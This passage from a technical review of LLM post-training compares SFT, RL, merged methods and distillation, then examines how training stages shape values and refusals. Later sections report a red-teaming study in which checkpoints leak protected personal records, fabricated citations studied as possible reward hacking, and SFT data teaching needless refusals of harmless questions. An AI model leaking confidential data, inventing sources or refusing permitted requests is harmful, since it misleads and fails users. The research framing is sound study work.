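The loss in this theorem is cross-entropy on the demonstrations, not error on the task. A model that matches the demonstrations exactly has the lowest possible loss, so any change raises the loss, even one that improves the model's performance on the task. If a quarter of the demonstrations for the ticket problem ended in the wrong answer, £60, RL could remove that mistake only by raising the loss.

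For RL followed by SFT, the proof assumes that RL has reached a local maximum of the reward and that SFT then moves the policy by at least some minimum KL divergence. It also assumes that the reward falls at least in proportion to that movement, which is close to assuming the conclusion. This last assumption would fail if a policy that always solves the ticket problem switched from one correct wording to another, because the policy would move without losing reward. A weaker result drops this assumption and limits only how much SFT can raise the reward, so SFT could still help.

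Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B with CoLA, a set of 10,657 English sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. When GRPO followed SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations jumped and ended above the base model's. When SFT followed GRPO, the reward fell sharply and final accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 69.5% for the base model. But about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a model that always answered "acceptable" would score about the same as either. For SFT followed by GRPO, they report the loss but not the accuracy, which would matter more to a developer.

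The theorem and the 12-point drop that Fu and colleagues saw when SFT came after RL both support some caution about that order. The theorem doesn't show that merging works better, since a merged method has to balance the same two objectives. Developers can also limit the damage from later SFT by choosing data close to the RL model's own outputs. For its larger Qwen3 models, Alibaba ran SFT after RL to add a mode that answers without reasoning. The reasoning examples in that stage came from the RL model, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

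### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that several papers on merged methods had compared them with broken versions of SFT. They traced the problem to two bugs in shared training software:

- **Dropped gradients.** When a batch doesn't fit in GPU memory, the program splits it into parts and adds up their gradients. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save more memory by running the optimiser on the CPU. From September 2024, it copied only the first part's gradients there. With a batch of 64 examples in eight parts, the model would learn from only eight examples. The run didn't crash, but its gradients were unusually small.
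- **Misweighted loss.** OpenRLHF, another library, averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one part has 100 response tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 900 with an average of 0.5. The correct average is 0.55, but the software would compute 0.75, and each token in the smaller part would count nine times as much as one in the larger.

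The merged methods ran in a different library, verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the first bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three seeds for each version.

| SFT software | Average on six tests (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss fixed | 49.1 |
| Gradients fixed | 53.4 |
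| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, as an independent check | 53.8 |

The gradient bug accounts for most of the gap, and the close match with verl is good evidence that the repaired version is correct. DeepSpeed has since adopted the fix.

The next table compares the two-stage pipeline with five merged methods. HPT uses SFT on a prompt when every sampled answer fails and GRPO otherwise. Prefix-RFT gives the policy the start of a demonstration, and the policy generates the rest. SFT scores 52.2% in this table instead of about 54% because the average covers a different set of tests. The last column covers five of the mathematics tests.

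| Method | Qwen 7B, mathematics (%) | Qwen 7B, other subjects (%) | Llama 8B, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
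| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

In mathematics, SFT followed by RL beat the best merged method by 3.8 points on Qwen and by 22.2 on Llama. The Llama result fits the sparse-reward argument. After SFT, about 60% of Llama's samples earned a reward when RL began. With the merged methods LUFFY and ReLIFT, that share started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps.

The amount of imitation may matter as much as the separation between the stages. SFT made three passes over about 46,000 demonstrations, or about 138,000 counting repeats. LUFFY used one demonstration per prompt, or 64,000 over the run, and ReLIFT's 138 SFT updates covered only about 8,800. Giving the merged methods as many demonstrations as SFT would test merging more directly.

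The 500-step run also used more compute. By Limozin and colleagues' formula, it took about 14.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. The 50-step version, with a learning rate five times as high, took only 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations and still beat every merged method in mathematics on Qwen.

### What remains in favour of merging

SRFT still led the two-stage model outside mathematics, with 62.5% against 59.9%. About three-quarters of that lead comes from the GPQA science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4% and the two-stage model 40.6%, a difference of about 11 questions out of 198.

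Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, each with a single seed. Their mathematics score for LUFFY was 3.8 points below the published 50.1%, but even the published score was lower than that of SFT alone. They took the other three methods' scores from those methods' papers, which used a simpler prompt for Llama. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* tried to include SRFT in its comparison, but training kept collapsing with the implementation it used.

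The bugs don't explain every weak baseline, since poor tuning held back Fu and colleagues' SFT run. Limozin and colleagues couldn't check the full SFT settings for ReLIFT and HPT and assumed that the same faults applied.

The experiments also do not show whether a merged stage would help after proper SFT. A few demonstrations could still help with problems the SFT checkpoint never solves. For now, the two-stage pipeline is better supported in mathematics at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and there is little reliable evidence for other tasks.

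### Off-policy and on-policy distillation

In off-policy distillation, a teacher model writes responses and the student learns to imitate them. Many of the SFT stages described above work this way, including those that used solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The student needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a closed model.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher evaluates every token. The advantage of the token at position t is

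$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.39. On average, this training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, measured on the student's own text. The calculation requires the teacher's probabilities and is simplest when the two models share a vocabulary.

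*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the American AI company Thinking Machines, points out that an RL program with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to do on-policy distillation. The change replaces the frozen reference model with the teacher, so the penalty pulls the policy towards a better model.

Scoring each token separately can show where a mistake is. In the £60 answer to the ticket problem, the only mistake is the children's price, but GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage. A good teacher gives a low probability to the wrong price but a high probability to the arithmetic that follows from it, so the penalty falls mostly on the price. Thinking Machines saw this in a real example, where the wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from the earlier steps.

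The usual version of on-policy distillation scores only the token the student sampled. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), comparing the student and teacher over more of the vocabulary gives the student more information at each position but takes more memory.

### Distillation against RL in 2025

DeepSeek-AI made an influential early comparison, using models larger than those covered here. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with RL for more than 10,000 steps and separately fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on R1's outputs. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the distilled model averaged 71.55% on the reasoning tests and the RL model 58.45%. Mistral found a much smaller gap at 24 billion parameters, 60.71% against 58.91%.

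The DeepSeek comparison was between an RL model with no SFT stage and a distilled model with no RL stage. It shows that good demonstrations can beat RL from a base model, but not that RL is useless after distillation. NVIDIA's long RL run later improved a model distilled from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical for small models, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

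Qwen3, a major release from Alibaba, used on-policy distillation to train its smaller models. The largest models went through SFT on long reasoning, RL on 3,995 checkable problems, a second SFT stage, and RL on more than 20 general tasks. The smaller models, including all five from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, skipped these stages. They first imitated the larger models' answers, then generated their own responses and learned from the probabilities the larger models assigned to each token. Thinking Machines reproduces Qwen's comparison for the 8-billion-parameter model.

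| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | GPU-hours for the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Off-policy distillation, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Off-policy distillation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Both second stages started from a similar checkpoint, so this is a much fairer comparison than DeepSeek's. On-policy distillation scored higher with a tenth of the GPU time. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also reports that distillation improved both pass@1 and pass@64. However, the 1,800 hours exclude the time spent training the teachers, which had been through RL themselves. Alibaba could use the same teachers for several small models, but a team training only one would need a ready-made teacher to save as much GPU time.

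Thinking Machines repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with SFT alone would take two million prompts and nine times as much compute as distillation. That estimate includes the compute for the first 400,000 prompts in the SFT total but not in the distillation total. If only the compute after the shared checkpoint is counted, the ratio falls to about seven. The 70% score for SFT alone is also an extrapolation.

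### Recipes in 2026

Developers now also use on-policy distillation to combine several versions of the same model. Lambert explains in *Q&A 3* that the emerging approach is to train a specialist for each kind of task and then distil them all into one student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was distilled from more than ten such specialists.

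*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Training began with SFT on millions of responses from larger models. Two RL stages followed, one for following instructions and one for science questions, tool use and structured output. Distillation came next, and then four more rounds of RL for human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

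The three teachers in the distillation stage were earlier versions of the model or branches from its SFT checkpoint. One came from the first two RL stages, and another had been through RL for human preferences. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint itself, because some of the RL had shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics. Distilling from this checkpoint acted like a KL penalty applied afterwards, pulling the policy back towards its old reference only on mathematics prompts.

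Yang and colleagues compared distillation with RL from the same starting checkpoint. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard v2, a judged chat test.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RL for human preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RL for human preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched RL on creative writing in 52 steps, a third as many as RL took, and did better on hard prompts. But one of its teachers had already been trained with RL for human preferences, and the 52 steps don't include that training. In a separate run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. The one-point gap between the methods is small for an exam with 30 questions.

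Smaller models show the same pattern. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% after the same number of updates and 35% after 240. The 8-billion-parameter teacher had already been trained with 105 steps of GRPO on the same kind of task, so the distilled student also benefited from RL.

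Using a teacher need not add much compute to each training step. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) notes that GRPO already runs a reference model over every response, and the teacher takes that model's place. In the paper's test, a student learning from a slightly larger teacher soon wrote shorter answers, so each training step took less time than in ordinary RL.

### When the teacher and student don't match

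A larger teacher isn't always better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "learnability gap", in which small student models learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a much stronger model's long reasoning.

The mismatch also affects on-policy distillation. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, compared it with a simpler method, in which the student writes its responses once, before training, and learns from the same set throughout. The teacher scores the responses only once, which made training up to 11 times faster. The simpler method did better in 14 of the 17 teacher-student pairs they tried.

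They measured how well each pair of models matched by counting the tokens that were among the 64 most likely next tokens for both. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Student and teacher | Overlap | Student before (%) | On-policy (%) | Reused responses (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and a 4B model | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
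| Qwen3-4B and a 30B model | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 and its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The first two rows somewhat exaggerate the benefit of reusing responses, because the on-policy runs in those rows allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens, while the reused ones stopped at 4,000. When both were limited to 4,000 tokens, the lead at the end of training was 9.5 points for the first pair and 4.2 for the second.

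Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a poorly matched student's responses grow longer during training and come to include text that the teacher would never write, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. The student's first responses are shorter and closer to what the teacher would write. It still matters that the student wrote them, because training on the teacher's own responses gave worse results.

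They also found that switching to on-policy distillation moved poorly matched students towards the same final score, wherever they started. This could explain why Acikgoz and colleagues found that distillation lowered an RL-trained model's score to almost the level the base model reached.

The main exception was a student model without instruction tuning. Its first responses were too poor to learn from repeatedly, and ordinary on-policy distillation worked better. A base model still seems to need either SFT first or fresh samples as it improves.

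### When a teacher can replace RL

Distillation can make a separate RL stage unnecessary for a small model when a teacher already does the task well and matching that teacher would be good enough. The Qwen3 results are the clearest example. The teacher should write in a style the student can follow, and on-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities. A developer who has only the teacher's text can distill only through SFT, and RL may still improve the model a good deal afterwards.

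RL remains useful when no available model does the task well, perhaps because the task involves a company's own tools or a new kind of problem. It is also a more direct way than distillation to surpass a teacher. Zhou and colleagues' model, for example, overtook GPT-4o only after RL. Pure on-policy distillation doesn't separately check the answer, so if the teacher is confidently wrong, training pushes the student towards the same mistake.

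A model can sometimes act as its own teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of the model is given a worked solution and scores the tokens of another copy that is given only the problem. This method beat GRPO on competition mathematics while using about an eighth as many tokens. But it needs verified solutions and a model capable enough to learn from them, which may rule out the smallest models.

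## Which stage sets a model's values, refusals and honesty?

SFT has the most influence on the opinions that small models express, at least when the preference data are of the kind developers commonly use, which contain little disagreement about values. When researchers add more disagreement, preference training can shift a model's stance further than SFT did. The evidence on refusals, invented sources and cooperation is weaker because most of it comes from released checkpoints whose training data differed in many ways.

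### Stances during SFT

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) through SFT and preference training. They treated a model's values as the positions its answers take on contested questions. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots.

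At each saved checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging over the answers and questions on topic T gives v(T)_s, the model's probability of taking stance s. The change over a training stage is the drift magnitude:

$$M_s(T) = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

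A second measure, drift time, is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability nears its highest or lowest point. The labels seem reliable, since two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

Of the two SFT datasets tested, WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. The probability was already close to its peak after 9% of training, which appears to be the first checkpoint saved, so most of the shift may have come even earlier. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and its probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

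Both results match the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supported the topic in question. Neither dataset was collected to teach opinions. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed both sides. A model fine-tuned on them therefore also learns to decline harmless questions about politics.

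### Why preference training changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference checkpoint and compares the two responses in each pair by their average log-probability per token.

They call the resulting drift minimal, which understates some of their results. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18, and PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20. DPO changed support by at most 0.07 on the three topics they tabulate, but it moved about 0.10 of the probability from neutral answers to opposition on both immigration and climate. These shifts are smaller than the 0.38 from SFT, though not always by much.

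The researchers attribute the smaller shifts to the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually taking the same stance. Suppose both responses to a question about immigration are neutral and labellers preferred the better organised one. If training makes neutral answers in general more likely, the log-probabilities of both responses rise by the same amount, and the DPO loss doesn't change because it depends only on the gap between them. The loss falls when the model moves towards what distinguishes the preferred response, in this case its organisation. A reward model trained on the same pair doesn't learn to score stances differently either, so PPO doesn't push the model towards neutral answers. The researchers measured the distance in stance between the two responses in each pair and found that it was close to zero for most pairs in both datasets.

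Neutral answers became less common with all three methods on all three tabulated topics, which weak contrast doesn't fully explain. Labellers may have preferred answers to refusals. Preference pairs of that kind would teach the model to take a position even though nobody was judging the position itself.

To test the explanation, the researchers widened the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. The supporting response was always preferred in one version of the data and always rejected in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the Llama-3-3B model fine-tuned on WildChat.

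| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With enough contrast, DPO overrode the stance that SFT had set, almost completely in both directions on abortion. SimPO strengthened support but produced hardly any opposition, and PPO had very little effect. Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern, except that DPO was less effective at moving it towards opposition. On immigration, DPO raised Qwen's support by 0.56 in one version and its opposition by only 0.16 in the other. For models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper reports much larger PPO shifts, of up to 0.54 towards opposition. But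 its drift figures for Llama and Qwen are identical in this case, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

The difference between the methods is harder to interpret than the effect of the data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for drifting from the SFT checkpoint, and a smaller KL coefficient did allow larger shifts. But DPO's learning rate was also 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's, and SFT's was 40 times as high. Those ratios follow common practice, so the results may well match what developers would see, but they don't show that PPO is inherently worse at changing a model's values.

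### Opinion mixtures and five training paths

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the opinions in the training data. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and kept those on which the majority answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, the researchers built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from the first group, p, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

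They trained three base models on these sets, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the last stage introduced the imbalance. If the finished model gives the first group's answer to n₁ questions and the second group's to n₂, its agreement score is

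$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

and its amplification is how much further this score lies from 50% than p does. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers that sides with Democrats on 85% of questions has an amplification of 15 points.

The next table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, excluding the balanced and the completely one-sided mixtures. "Covered" questions are those with paraphrases in the training data. The highest possible score is 25, and a model that stayed perfectly balanced would score −25.

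| Training path | Covered questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered by the training data, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance on average, and the two ending in GRPO exaggerated it least. Only one of the 45 combinations of path, model and groups did the opposite. On other questions, the models still moved towards the majority in the mixture, but by less than the mixture would suggest.

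Part of the amplification arises because Liu and colleagues counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. A model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would give the majority's answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, so it would be counted as choosing that answer every time. When they scored the whole probability distribution instead, amplification fell for every path, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear.

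DPO has a further reason to exaggerate. Suppose a share p of the pairs for a question prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂, and the rest prefer y₂. The DPO loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At β = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, a 60–40 split multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained policy would give the majority's answer 98% of the time. Real runs may stop well before that point, but they move towards it.

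Liu and colleagues suggest that learning under GRPO slows once most of the eight sampled answers agree. DPO makes a model very confident, which would explain why GRPO after DPO exaggerated least.

Writing out reasoning before answering also made a large difference. Models trained and tested that way sided with each group roughly in proportion to its share of the data, so they learned the imbalance but didn't exaggerate it. The finding that post-training amplifies opinions therefore applies mainly to direct answers on familiar questions.

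### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can remove a preference that a model has already learned. They fine-tuned 11 copies of each model on the 11 party mixtures. Across the Llama copies, agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then tried every mixture in the final stage to find one that would bring each copy back to equal agreement with both parties. The table shows how many of the 11 copies no mixture could bring back.

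| Later training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| GRPO | At most 2 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A second round of SFT worked from every starting point, always with a nearly balanced mixture of 40% to 60%. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little. Undoing a strong preference required a clear majority of answers from the other side.

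The loss functions explain this difference. SFT on a balanced mixture has its lowest loss when the two answers are equally likely, whatever the model did before. In the DPO formula, a balanced mixture makes the last term zero, so the best policy keeps the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives one party's answer a probability of 1%, about 61% of the pairs must favour that answer before the two become equally likely. If it gives the answer a probability of 0.01%, about 72% must.

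GRPO ran without a KL penalty here, so a pull toward the reference model can't explain why the model kept its preferences. Sampling probably explains it, because a model that almost never gives the other party's answer has few chances to be rewarded for it.

Two features of the design make the later stages look weaker than they might otherwise. SFT's learning rate was again 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. In the three-stage paths, the first two stages both used the unbalanced mixture, so the models had learned the preference twice before the final stage, which was meant to remove it.

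How easily a model's preference changed under pressure also depended on which training stages had produced it. When prompts mentioned the opposing answer, sometimes attributing it to the public or to researchers, Llama models that had leaned Democratic after both SFT and a second stage switched on 2% of questions. Those that had been neutral after SFT and leaned Democratic only after the second stage switched on 9%. Two checkpoints with the same agreement score can therefore respond differently to the same pressure.

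### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that SFT data shape a model's opinions even when DPO or RL follows, and that DPO can shift those opinions strongly if the two answers in each pair express different ones. In Liu and colleagues' data, every DPO pair contrasts one group's answer with the other's, so their experiments correspond to Bhatia and colleagues' widened contrast, not to ordinary preference data. Both studies also found that the starting checkpoint limits how far later preference training moves a model.

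The two studies seem to disagree about RL. In one, PPO hardly moved the stances of the models fine-tuned on WildChat, even with strong contrast, while in the other, models learned the opinion mixture through GRPO. But the PPO study used free-form answers, a learned reward model and a KL penalty, whereas the GRPO study used numbered options, a rule that checked which option the model chose, and no KL penalty. RL itself therefore doesn't seem to protect the values that SFT has set.

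Neither study ran preference training before SFT, so SFT may look like the stage that sets values partly because it comes first, when a base model has no settled way of answering. Liu and colleagues' base models, for example, chose the first listed option on at least 95% of questions, so their answers did not indicate political opinions. But SFT was also the most effective way to change opinions when it came last. Together with its high learning rates, this suggests that SFT overwrites earlier training, and that a developer who adds a final round of SFT should retest the model's values.

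### Refusals and confidentiality in Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5 checkpoints that let researchers compare safety stage by stage across a complete training recipe. The SFT data included about 16,000 refusal-style safety examples, about 0.4% of the 3.7 million text conversations. The 349,300 RL prompts included no safety prompts. DPO then used judgements of truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the 8-billion-parameter model finished with SDPO, the stage based on the developers' charter of values.

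Any change in refusals during RL is therefore a side effect. SDPO, the last stage, raised the 8B model's score on a test of agreement with the charter by about 10 points, which is the clearest sign that the stage did what the team intended.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested the checkpoints independently in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*. The 90 scenarios, across six languages, gave the models invented personal records and a rule against disclosing them to other people. A program then checked whether the replies contained protected details.

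On one set of indirect requests, the 8B model disclosed details in 71% of cases after SFT, 82% after RL and 97% after DPO. SDPO changed the rate little. The 70B model's rate rose from 84% after SFT to 96% after RL. On direct requests, the 70B model's disclosure rate fell from 32% to 4% after DPO, while the 8B model's stayed fairly stable and was 26% in the released version. DPO increased how often the models removed an author's credit from a text on request, from 48% to 56% at 8B and from 56% to 70% at 70B. The 8B model's rate of stereotyped answers changed little from stage to stage.

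A developer who tested only direct requests would conclude that DPO made the 70B model much safer and would miss its failures on indirect requests. A plausible reason for the difference is that RL and DPO rewarded accurate, helpful answers, and an indirect request can look like an ordinary request for help. No experiment has tested this explanation by adding confidentiality examples to either stage.

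With thinking mode on, the 8B model already exposed protected details in its reasoning or its answer in 88% of complete replies after SFT, and the rate stayed between 87% and 91% through every later stage.

The rise from 71% to 97% is large, but it comes from single training runs, and Chang and colleagues found across 150 models that changing only the seed can shift safety results considerably. The charter result also depended on the test, since SDPO brought answers closer to the published principles but did not make the model noticeably better at keeping a confidentiality rule.

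Disclosure rates also can't show whether a model has become more careful or just refuses more often, since a model that refused everything would never leak a record. To tell the two apart, evaluators also need to test each checkpoint on harmless requests, including ones that closely resemble the harmful requests, such as a patient asking for their own record. The WildChat results suggest that SFT data can quickly teach unnecessary refusals. Preference training could then reduce these refusals if labellers like direct answers, or increase them if labellers reward caution.

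### Invented citations

Honesty is hard to measure, but a citation to a work that doesn't exist is an easily defined form of dishonest output. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Naboulsi asked whether post-training makes models invent sources because answers that look sourced earn higher rewards. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

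The study covers 12 checkpoints, four each from Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B: the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and the final release. Each checkpoint answered 900 questions on American case law, scientific research and medicine with four different prompts, which gave 43,200 responses. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had a real but obscure one, and a third had none. Naboulsi checked the citations against legal and academic databases, then had a language model with web search review those the databases hadn't confirmed.

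On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated probability that a response contained a fabricated citation, or a real one that didn't support the claim, rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final models. Most of the rise came between the base and SFT models, after which the rate levelled off.

The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rate doesn't mean they were more honest. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one citation.

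| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7 | 66.6 | 84.1 | 84.2 |

SFT accounts for about 70% of the total increase in each family, and DPO for nearly all the rest. Responses with more citations also have more chances to fail. If 40% of a model's citations were fabricated, independently of one another, a response with one citation would fail 40% of the time and a response with two would fail 64%. Part of the increase therefore comes from models citing more, on top of any change in how often each citation is false.

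Fabrication did not rise significantly faster on questions with obscure sources, contrary to Naboulsi's main prediction, which assumed that the incentive to invent a source would be greatest there. The odds of fabrication rose by a factor of 2.41 per stage overall, and the extra factor for obscure sources was 1.09 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). The test had only a 73% chance of detecting the planned effect. Adding three checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated extra factor fell slightly below 1.

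The prompt had a much clearer effect. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of the post-trained models from 34% to 74%, while the rate for the three base models fell from 9% to under 1%. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect on the post-trained models, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. Telling models they could admit uncertainty cut the share of responses with any citation from 68% with a neutral prompt to 32%.

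Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since models that simply follow instructions would also produce more citations when asked. The timing is another reason for doubt, because most of the rise in citations appeared after SFT, before any reward was used. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the SFT demonstrations came from models trained with RL. Researchers could test for reward hacking by running RL twice from the same SFT checkpoint, once with a reward that counts citations and once with a reward that checks them.

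The exact rates are less certain than the overall pattern. The database check alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, so the study needed the second review. One person supplied all of those labels. Under the originally registered analysis, the final rate on obscure sources was 49.8% instead of 56.7%.

### Cooperation in repeated games

In *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), social behaviour also changed mostly at SFT. The study compares 21 checkpoints of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters from seven model families. Each family has a base model, an SFT model and a model further trained with DPO, GRPO or RL from human feedback.

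Copies of the same checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven games. In the public goods game, for example, each player either keeps a token or puts it into a shared pool. Every contributed token returns between 0.4 and 0.8 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes loses part of the token but benefits the group. The models had access to either the last two rounds or the last forty.

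The table shows the average cooperation rate with forty visible rounds, across the four payoff settings the paper tabulates for each game. For the traveller's dilemma, where the player who claims less gets a bonus, it shows the average claim as a percentage of the allowed range.

| Game | Base | SFT | After DPO or RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 |
| Shared resource | 64.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
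| Donation | 53.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Volunteering | 75.6 | 46.9 | 39.7 |
| Joint project | 86.8 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 39.5 | 67.1 | 61.6 |

In the first five games, SFT lowered cooperation by 10 to 40 points, and the later stage usually changed it much less. Cooperation also fell from the base model in the trust game, which is not in the table. In the traveller's dilemma, however, post-trained models cooperated more by making higher claims, which leave both players better off when the claims match.

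Showing models more past rounds also reduced cooperation, and the effect was larger after post-training. Averaged over the six games with two choices, extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after DPO or RL. At both later stages, the decline was larger than the base model's in six of the seven families. In five families, the base model cooperated more with the longer history.

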